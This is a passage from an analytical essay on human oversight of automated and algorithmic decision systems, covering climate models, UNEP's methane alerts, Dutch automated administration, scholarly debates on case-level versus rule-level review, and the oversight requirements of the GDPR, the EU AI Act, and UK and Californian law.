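Suppose one country can remove a tonne of sulphur for $500, but only 10% of its emissions reach a vulnerable forest. In a second country, removal costs $800 a tonne, but 40% of emissions reach the forest. Keeping a tonne off the forest therefore costs $5,000 in the first country and $2,000 in the second. The model would recommend larger cuts in the second country, even though each tonne removed there costs more, whereas a flat 30% cut would treat both countries the same.

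Negotiators, rather than the software, had to decide how much damage to tolerate, because even the best equipment available could not have brought all of Europe below its critical loads. They asked for model runs with different targets and started from a scenario that closed at least 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition and the critical loads. Governments also supplied and checked much of the data about their own countries, and modellers compared the results with those of two other models.

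In the negotiations that followed, Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83% from their 1980 level by 2000. Britain accepted only 50% by that date, with 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010. The treaty kept the model's central idea, that countries should make different cuts depending on the harm they cause and the cost of preventing it, but political bargaining determined the final numbers.

The 2016 article left open whether the people reviewing a climate model's advice could order a new run on different assumptions. The RAINS negotiators could, and they could also depart from the result. The model's narrow purpose helped, as did its logic, which officials could follow. The countries also had opposing interests, so each had a reason to look for mistakes that would cost it money, but less reason to look for mistakes in its own favour.

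### Approving the IPCC's summaries line by line

Governments have a different kind of control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN. Integrated assessment models supply many of the scenarios in its reports on cutting emissions. Scientists write a full report, which can run to thousands of pages, and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then meet, usually for about a week, and approve the summary line by line. They work by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a sentence. The scientists attend to make sure the wording stays consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without approving each line.

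Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report. He said delegates at the Berlin meeting objected to so much of the summary's section on that subject that they agreed to it only after the authors removed about three-quarters of its text. The chapter kept the material, but far fewer officials read the chapters than the summary.

Delegates thus have a lot of control over the wording but very little over the modelling. They cannot change a discount rate during the meeting to see how it affects the scenarios in front of them. In 2019 Johannes Emmerling and colleagues calculated that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% would more than double today's carbon price and more than halve the amount by which the world overshoots its carbon budget and then has to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A delegate could approve every sentence about a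 scenario that relies on carbon removal without learning that a lower discount rate would have required less of it.

The IPCC tries to avoid making recommendations. Its rule is that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so a government that approves the text commits itself to a description of the evidence but remains free to choose what to do. The main benefit of approval is political, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in climate negotiations.

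### Methane alerts

Environmental agencies already use AI for a narrower task, finding individual leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses satellite images to find large plumes and warns the government and company responsible. Because MARS deals with one leak at a time, its reviewers are in the execution loop, whereas DICE and RAINS help people choose a rule.

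*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the system's AI models. Every day the model processes new images of about 3,800 sites. It compares each image with a similar cloud-free one from the previous three months, accounts for the wind, and estimates the probability that the image shows a plume. The researchers labelled nearly 88,000 images by hand, sometimes spending five minutes on one. They developed the model with the images from before 2024, about half of the total, and kept the rest for testing.

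The test set contained 43,529 images from 2024, in which analysts had verified 1,813 plumes. With the threshold at 0.5, the model found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. Because plumes are rare, this would mean roughly 3,300 false alarms and 1,400 real detections, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would cut false alarms to roughly 400, or about 1% of the images without a plume, but the model would miss 42% of the plumes instead of 21%.

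Mateo-Garcia and colleagues put more weight on finding plumes than on avoiding false alarms, so they use a lower detection threshold. This only makes sense because analysts check the flags and can discard false alarms before anyone else sees them. If the system sent its warnings automatically, most would be false, and governments would soon have good reason to ignore them.

Without the AI, these analysts would have to look through about 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes. The researchers estimate that a team of five can handle the incoming data with the AI, while dozens of people would be needed without it.

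At least two analysts independently review each flag before UNEP sends a warning, according to UNEP's 2026 report *Spotlighting Opportunity* (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today*, 2026). They check whether the plume is real and work out whom to warn. The second task needs a person because oil and gas sites often change hands and no complete database of their owners exists. Mateo-Garcia's team gives this as the reason UNEP cannot fully automate the alerts.

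The 2026 report also found that AI-assisted work had identified 80–85% of confirmed methane detections before expert review, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). Analysts found the remaining 15–20%, and UNEP uses those cases to improve the models. The 80–85% figure covers only plumes that people confirmed. It excludes false alarms and plumes that both the AI and the analysts missed, so it does not measure the system's accuracy.

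#### What happens after an alert

UNEP can check an alert carefully, but it cannot make anyone act on it. In October 2025, Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reported that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12%. The latest figure, published in June, is 13% (UNEP, 2026). UNEP has sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries since 2023. A response means that someone investigated the alert and sent information back, not necessarily that anyone repaired the leak. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major leaks by 2030, and only 10 countries had reached that level by June.

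Low response rates to methane alerts sometimes reflect technical barriers and do not necessarily mean indifference, according to New Energy World, the Energy Institute's magazine. To help governments respond, the International Energy Agency worked with UNEP on a five-step guide, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Governments may also investigate alerts without reporting back, so the rate may understate how often they act.

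*Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reported that UNEP had confirmed action to cut emissions at 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026. Comparing those 46 sources with 5,000 alerts would understate the system's effectiveness, because one leak can set off many alerts. Between January 2024 and February 2026, the model that Mateo-Garcia's team describes led to 2,776 notifications about 458 sources, or about six per source.

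The largest success that the team reports was at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, where a gas disposal site had leaked since at least 1999. Scientists had already seen the leak in satellite images from 2021, so finding it did not require AI. From June 2024, UNEP sent repeated notifications based on the model's detections. Algeria appointed officials to respond, and UNEP staff presented the case again at a training course they ran there. The officials promised to investigate, and the leak stopped on October 14, 2024. The end of the leak prevented an estimated 27,500 tonnes of methane emissions a year, which over 20 years has about the same warming effect as the annual emissions of 500,000 cars.

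## The case for controlling the rules rather than each decision

The economists who chose DICE's discount rate had far more influence over its recommended carbon tax than any official who later checked the arithmetic. Some writers on automated government think the same is true of systems that make decisions about individual people. They think people should focus on controlling the rules, because one rule settles thousands of cases and people can debate and test it before it affects anyone.

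When there are millions of decisions, checking the rules is more practical than checking each decision. The Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million income tax returns a year, and computers decide some 90% of them, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). Spending ten minutes on each of those 9.9 million returns would take about 1,000 full-time officials, who could still easily miss a fault in the rules. If a rule overcharged one taxpayer in a thousand, each official would see about ten such cases a year, scattered among nearly 10,000 other returns, and might not notice a pattern. Analysts who tested the rule on the previous year's returns before adopting it could find all these cases together and prevent the overcharges with one correction.

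A parliament can also debate a general rule, such as how much parents should contribute to a student's costs, when it couldn't debate every student's case. However, a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule covers, so rule-makers need to find mistakes early.

### How discretion moved to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials in two Dutch public services lost their discretion to the people who design software. It starts from the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public and have a lot of freedom in applying the rules.

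The officials who awarded student grants once relied on their own judgment. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. From then on, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

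Traffic fines changed more abruptly, in 1990. Before then, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to designers, lawyers and IT specialists, who now decided, for every case at once, what a vague term in the law meant and which agencies' databases to connect. When they turned the student finance law into software, for example, they interpreted its rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court did not accept. The policy loop therefore includes a stage that legislators may never see, in which specialists translate the law into code. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) also finds that officials increasingly exercise discretion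 in advance, through the design of algorithms, and asks how well courts can review such technical choices.

The shift has benefits. A computer will not reduce a student's grant because she can sew unless someone writes that into the rule, where others may find it. Bovens and Zouridis also cited research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. A partly automated office may therefore make more errors than a fully automated one.

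The main objection is that general rules miss cases nobody foresaw. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might get a smaller fine. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the collection agency had no staff to consider them. Bovens and Zouridis called this problem "digital rigidity" and saw it as a new form of arbitrariness, because software that ignores relevant circumstances can treat people as unfairly as a biased official.

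Their remedies included hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust, and citizen panels to help refine the software. A hardship clause brings back case-level review for the people who ask for it. The rules need this review too, since it was a court that found fault with the designers' reading of the travel rules. Control through rules alone works best where a law has an if-then structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, and less well where a law lists interests for an official to weigh.

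### Auditing a rule and auditing a person

If designers hold this much discretion, it matters whether outsiders can examine how they used it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argued that this can be easier than examining human judgement. A manager who rejects a job applicant may not know their own reasons, and nobody can replay the decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Investigators with access to an algorithm can run that test. They can also check what data the designers used and what outcome they told the algorithm to predict.

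Kleinberg and colleagues argued that this holds only if regulation covers how algorithms are designed, so that the designers' choices become visible. They warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Even systems that use explicit rules and no machine learning can be hard to audit. Zouridis and colleagues reported that the rules behind Dutch child benefit and income tax decisions were "virtually untraceable". Programmers had added to the software for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of it. An auditor could still test such a system with invented cases, but could not read the rule that parliament had supposedly approved.

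Human decisions are also easier to audit than the argument suggests. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure unjustified disparities in both human and algorithmic decisions. It would detect an employer who favoured one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended to. Algorithms still have an advantage, though a smaller one, because auditors can test them before they are used on anyone. With human decisions, auditors can find a statistical pattern only after many people have gone through the process.

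### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that governments should stop relying on human review of individual cases to make algorithms safe. Green gathered 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that call for such review. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely. Green found the documents by searching and reading rather than by sampling, so the counts show the range of policies but not how common each type is.

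Green argued that people cannot do what the policies require, since in most experiments reviewers were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong. Green also argued that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff.

A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court shows how a reviewer can make a questionable system seem acceptable. The court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

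Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use the software more responsible than the investigators who relied on it.

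Green would replace this approach with institutional oversight, in two stages:

1. The agency publishes a written case for using the algorithm. It has to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that staff who will work with it can do so effectively. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals concerned.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the case, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval.

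Some uses would fail at once because they violate basic rights, however accurate the software is. For the rest, the right role for an algorithm would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much the decision needs individual judgement:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
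| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

So Green would still leave some decisions to human judgement. An institution would first decide which of the four boxes a system belongs in, and in three of them people would decide alone or take the lead.

Green's local model for the second stage is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American "notice and comment" procedure, under which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and explains how it took them into account.

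Green wants agencies to prove that individual reviewers are effective, but offers no comparable evidence that council review or public comment is an effective way to catch bad algorithms. Elected bodies may also lack the staff to do this. Bovens and Zouridis warned in 2002 that elected bodies had little expertise in computing, and suggested that audit offices or a separate regulator could help. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues wrote that political control of government IT was still quite limited.

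Controlling the rules is difficult partly because software changes after it is approved. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building periodically sends management suggestions for minor improvements. The group has no formal decision-making power but steers much of the development. A council that approved the original system might never hear of such changes, even if together they substantially altered the rule.

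An oversight body can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the organisations it oversees. Under Green's proposal, the agency that wants an algorithm also writes the justification for it, and an overworked council may have little other evidence. Case-level review has an advantage here, because a claimant who appeals has a strong reason to look for mistakes and doesn't need funding from the agency.

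### Carrying out the user's will

Green's argument is about where oversight works best. Wood (2026) makes a more philosophical claim, that a person can control a system nobody supervises. Wood takes up the 2016 article's distinction and concludes that what matters is whether people are in the policy loop.

Wood argues that machines carry out processes rather than make decisions. If users understand a machine well enough to predict what it will do, and limit where, when and how it operates, then its actions follow from their choices. Suppose an anti-tank weapon cannot reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over their judgement, and Wood's main example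 is decision support software. On this view, an official who writes a rule and leaves a machine to apply it may have more control than one who approves recommendations all day.

The argument assumes that users act in good faith, know the system's limits and can foresee the range of likely results. It does not apply to systems that keep learning once in use. A public agency can meet some of these conditions by limiting which cases the system decides. In 2014 the Dutch child benefit agency decided 77% of applications by computer and gave the rest to officials, for example when a child was born abroad and the data were incomplete.

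Other conditions are harder to meet. An agency whose own experts cannot find its decision rules does not know the system's limits. It also cannot easily foresee the results, because other agencies reuse its output. The Dutch tax authority's decision, for example, also sets a person's official income, which other offices use to calculate means-tested benefits. In some of these linked systems, staff cannot delete a wrong entry, only attach a note saying it is wrong.

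Wood defends the assumption of good faith by arguing that no rule would matter to people acting in bad faith. But public law is designed partly to guard against officials who are careless or under pressure to save money, which is one reason citizens can appeal.

One of Wood's own examples shows that the argument leaves out how a system treats people who don't control it. A smart thermostat learns to keep its owner comfortable, and cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. A visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat but has failed in a moral duty to the visitor. If so, we can use control to decide whom to blame, but it does not protect the visitor. People who apply for benefits are in the same position, since a system can do exactly what the agency wants and still treat them badly.

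Wood focuses on weapons but expects the argument to apply elsewhere, partly because a form of control that is acceptable in war should be acceptable where less is at stake. But the two settings also differ in procedure, since a benefits office usually owes its claimants reasons and a hearing, which soldiers do not have to give an enemy before they attack.

### Directives written in advance

Devitt's "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons would put much of this planning into a single document. It would describe the system, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. Commanders would also watch simulations beforehand, with cyber defences slowed down and long undersea patrols sped up so that people could follow them.

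The military is borrowing this approach from civilian life. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Devitt acknowledges that their record is poor. They have helped some people, including patients with dementia, but much research finds that they do not lead to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and discussing every possible combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very difficult.

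Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions and will not later depart from its agreed instructions. Restricting its functions helps because it leaves fewer situations to plan for. Consistently following instructions helps much less, because care directives often fail when the situation differs from what the patient imagined.

The medical model offers a useful standard for approving a rule. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts over time than if they had a single conversation. Devitt argues that commanders likewise cannot be morally responsible for a directive if they were given only part of the relevant information. By that standard, a minister who approves a benefits algorithm without seeing its test results has exercised little control over it.

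The comparison is weakest on who bears the risk. Patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas commanders write them about other people. Devitt accepts this, but notes that commanders may still face legal responsibility and "moral injury", the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. A government agency is in the commander's position, because the people its rule affects did not write it, and most never had a chance to explain how their own case might differ.

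## The case for a human decision in each case

People usually learn how a rule treats their case only when an agency applies it to them. Supporters of case-level review argue that a person should be available to review the case at that point. Better rules would mean fewer people are treated wrongly, but those who are could not have asked for a different rule beforehand, because they did not know they would need one.

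### Facts the model does not have

The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared predictions by formula with predictions by experts. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to predict a 90% chance that they will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would lower the estimate, but the equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for a researcher to have collected useful data on them.

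*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example. Software may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That assumption is wrong if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or if the clinic has no blood. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. The software's designers could add a question about transfusions, but not about exceptions that nobody has foreseen.

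Meehl would start from the statistic for the group and abandon it only on learning something decisive. His argument is narrower and easier to defend than an older objection to statistics. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. But an official who ignores the group statistic still has to rely on something, often a vague memory of similar cases.

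In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust also warned that experts who can depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The broken-leg example therefore supports overrides based on a specific fact that someone can check, but gives little support to overrides based only on an official's feeling that a score is too high.

### A hearing, an answer and a way to object

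Some people think that an agency can wrong a claimant even when its decision is correct, if nobody listened to them first. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two forms of this argument. In the strong form, letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats them as an object. In the weaker form, a human is needed because claimants should be able to explain their circumstances, hear reasons and challenge the result. The weaker form is more useful for designing a review because it identifies what the reviewer must do, whereas an official could technically satisfy the strong form by approving every file unread.

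Some evidence suggests that the public cares who decides. A 2021 study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate as the role of AI grew. But they cared far more about whether the data had been collected specifically for that decision or bought from a company that compiles data from many sources. An agency that wants public trust may therefore gain more from better-sourced data than from adding a human reviewer.

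A human decision-maker can also answer for the outcome. A claimant can ask an official for reasons, and a court or manager can overrule or discipline them. Holding the official responsible is fair only if they had the power, information and time to decide differently. Otherwise they become what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

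Doctors in many American states are close to this position. Before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs, they must consult software that looks for signs of misuse. The company behind NarxCare, a widely used score, says the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients, and the threat of prosecution gives those patients' doctors a strong personal reason not to correct it.

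Finally, people need a way to contest decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MIDAS, which sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked. If people did not reply, the system charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

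The cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole improvement. An error rate of 44% is also still terrible. Much of the harm came from a rule that treated a failure to respond as guilt, which the agency could have changed without reviewing any cases. But the people it accused had no effective way to tell anyone that the rule was failing. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision.

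### Huq's case for a better machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the most thorough reply to these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He found no general justification for a legal right to have a human decide one's case.

Huq argued that every machine decision already involves humans at some stage, because people choose a system's training data and what it should predict. A right to a human decision would therefore add something only if it required a person to act after the system had classified a particular individual, so human involvement in the policy loop would not be enough.

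The person who steps in at that stage may replace correct results with wrong ones, because machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. Huq's main example is sentencing in the American federal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work much like a simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

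Huq thinks that limiting review to people who appeal would not solve the problem. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq then invents an "Elizabeth Taylor", whom the system rightly refused but who appeals anyway, and doubts that officials can cheaply tell the two apart. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the strength of their case. In Psyche, Huq imagined wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved, and winning often enough to increase the total number of errors.

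For example, suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Then 20 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 200 of those rightly refused. If reviewers decide 80% of each group's appeals correctly, they will approve 16 deserving claimants and 40 undeserving ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 74.

Huq also questioned whether a human hearing is more dignified. A claimant may have to discuss their failings with a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike them. Some people would prefer a machine. Some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot did, because they did not feel judged. If the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, as a speed limit does, the reviewer may have to ignore anything else the claimant says.

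Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Huq uses the term more broadly. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards, and must respect privacy, equality and due process. Courts and regulators would enforce the right mainly by examining the whole system. Huq would keep machines away from moral judgements and from anything nobody can measure well, so they would not decide many of the questions that trials settle.

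### What a better machine would still miss

Huq counts errors as if they were all equally bad. In the invented example, appeals reduce the number of people wrongly refused from 50 to 34. Leaving aside the cost of hearing them, the appeals do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal does more than two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful approval. This defence is weaker when the budget is fixed because, as Huq points out, an undeserving claimant may then take a benefit that would have gone to someone in need.

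The sentencing evidence is also less damaging to the case for human decisions than it seems. It shows that judges with more freedom disagreed more, which is a serious problem if the same crime brings a longer sentence in one courtroom than in another. But a rule can treat everyone consistently and still be wrong. Huq acknowledged that disparity alone does not show that a system is flawed.

Even perfect calibration would not help the person with the broken leg. If a model gives 1,000 people a 90% chance of something and it happens to 900 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet the other 100 may have had good reasons to expect a different result. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also argue that automated systems favour facts that are easy to put into numbers. They think this changes the decision, because a system built around measurable facts answers a different question. They too accept that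 humans often review an algorithm's output badly, so their argument does not show that adding a reviewer would fix this.

The right Huq proposes also has a practical difficulty. Catherine Taylor could show an official that the system had the wrong information about her, but she could hardly have audited its training data. Outsiders often learn from individual complaints that a system needs auditing, and Huq accepts that such complaints can help reveal wider faults.

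Huq's argument is most persuasive against requiring officials to approve every decision, because that takes time they could spend testing the system. It is much less persuasive against letting someone who has been refused present a specific fact to an official who can act on it.

### Choosing what the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues object to laws that add a person to an automated decision without saying what that person should achieve, but they take no side on whether people or machines should decide. Lawmakers often assume that humans will supply whatever the machine lacks, and overlook how working with the machine changes what people do. The table lists the nine human roles the paper identifies, with a possible test for each.

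| Role | What the person is there to do | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a result to unusual circumstances | The person and software together make fewer mistakes than the software alone |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | The person succeeds in realistic drills |
| Justificatory | Explain decisions | The reasons given are the real ones |
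| Dignitary | Ensure that people are treated with respect | Those affected feel that someone listened |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | The person blamed could have prevented the harm |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has responded to worries about automation | The person only has to be there |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The delay prevents harm |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | The job still exists |
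| Interface | Help people use the system | People can use it without trouble |

The same reviewer can succeed in one role and fail in another. Suppose an officer spends half an hour with each claimant, listens carefully and explains the software's result, but never changes it. Claimants may feel respected and understand their decisions better, but any errors remain. A colleague who fixes mistakes in a back office without speaking to claimants corrects the errors but provides neither of those benefits. Unless the agency decides beforehand what it wants from its reviewers, it can defend almost any arrangement by pointing to whichever role the reviewer fills.

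The role also determines what the reviewer needs. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs only to understand how the software reached them. Stating the role openly makes it harder to disguise one aim as another. For example, professionals who want to protect their jobs may say they are needed to catch errors, even when better software might catch more.

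Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system, including the reviewer's screen, training and workload. American railway rules already do this for automatic train control. Designers must limit how much information operators have to process, and the system must warn operators before they need to act and explain what the automation is doing. Warnings must match the level of danger, and displays can use no more than seven colours. However, it is much easier to test whether a train stopped than whether an official treated a claimant fairly.

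### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

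The article does not say how good the human review must be, as Tech Policy Press has pointed out. European data protection authorities partly filled this gap with guidance adopted in 2018. For the review to count as real involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA claimed it had made no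 decision.

This ruling may mean that an official's signature does not take a decision outside Article 22 if a system gives the official a score that largely determines the answer. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may use solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This proposal is separate from the law that changed the EU AI Act in 2026.

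Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stay alert to automation bias, and stop the system. For some forms of biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

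Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act for making nobody responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. Developers had to make oversight possible, but the organisations using the systems only had to follow the instructions. Article 26 of the final Act partly fixes this by requiring those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it doesn't limit how many cases each person must review.

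These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed their original start date of August 2, 2026. They will now apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Annex III covers many systems used in education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts, according to DLA Piper, another law firm. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

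### The British and Californian tests

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but one factor is how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they can change how much review is required without a new Act.

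Organisations that make significant decisions without such involvement must inform the person, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act also permits these decisions in more situations than before, although the National Law Review notes that stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* reports that most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on February 5, 2026.

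California's regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), give a more precise test. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements for that technology, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules apply to businesses, so they could protect a job applicant but not someone claiming welfare from the state.

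A business that meets this test avoids the rules on automated decisions, as the National Law Review explains. Its customers then lose the rights to opt out and to learn how the software contributed to the decision. The British law and the GDPR create a similar incentive, because enough human involvement takes a decision outside their special protections. If courts accept a superficial review, people could lose those protections without getting a careful human decision.

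The table compares what the laws require of reviewers and whether they also cover how organisations design the rules.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Making of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | Power to change the decision (guidance) | Required (guidance) | All relevant data (guidance) | No minimum | Organisations must assess the risks of extensive automated profiling |
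| **EU AI Act** | Power to disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training required | Enough to understand the system and its output | No minimum | Developers must manage risks and check training data |
| **UK Act** | Not specified | Not specified | The person affected can comment | No minimum | Left to other data protection rules |
| **California** | Power to change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | No minimum | Businesses must assess risks |

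The lack of a minimum time per case is a serious weakness. An officer who has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, however much training and authority they have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and EU law favours some kinds of review that may not work.

The four laws do cover the policy loop, but mostly by making organisations examine their own systems. The AI Act goes furthest, since it regulates training data and design, and requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. Green proposed that an elected body approve a system's rules before an agency uses them, but none of the four laws generally requires this. A claimant who wins a review can get their own refusal reversed, but the threshold that caused it can stay in place for everyone else.

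## The case that the distinction fits civilian decisions badly

The distinction between the policy loop and the execution loop may describe civilian decisions badly for three reasons. First, reviewing one case can change the rule for later ones. When a claimant wins a review, the agency may start deciding similar claims the same way, whereas nothing that happens to one ship changes what a naval mine does to the next. Second, civilian policy has no commander. Third, officials usually have more time than soldiers and owe more to the people they decide about.

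### Rules that grow out of cases

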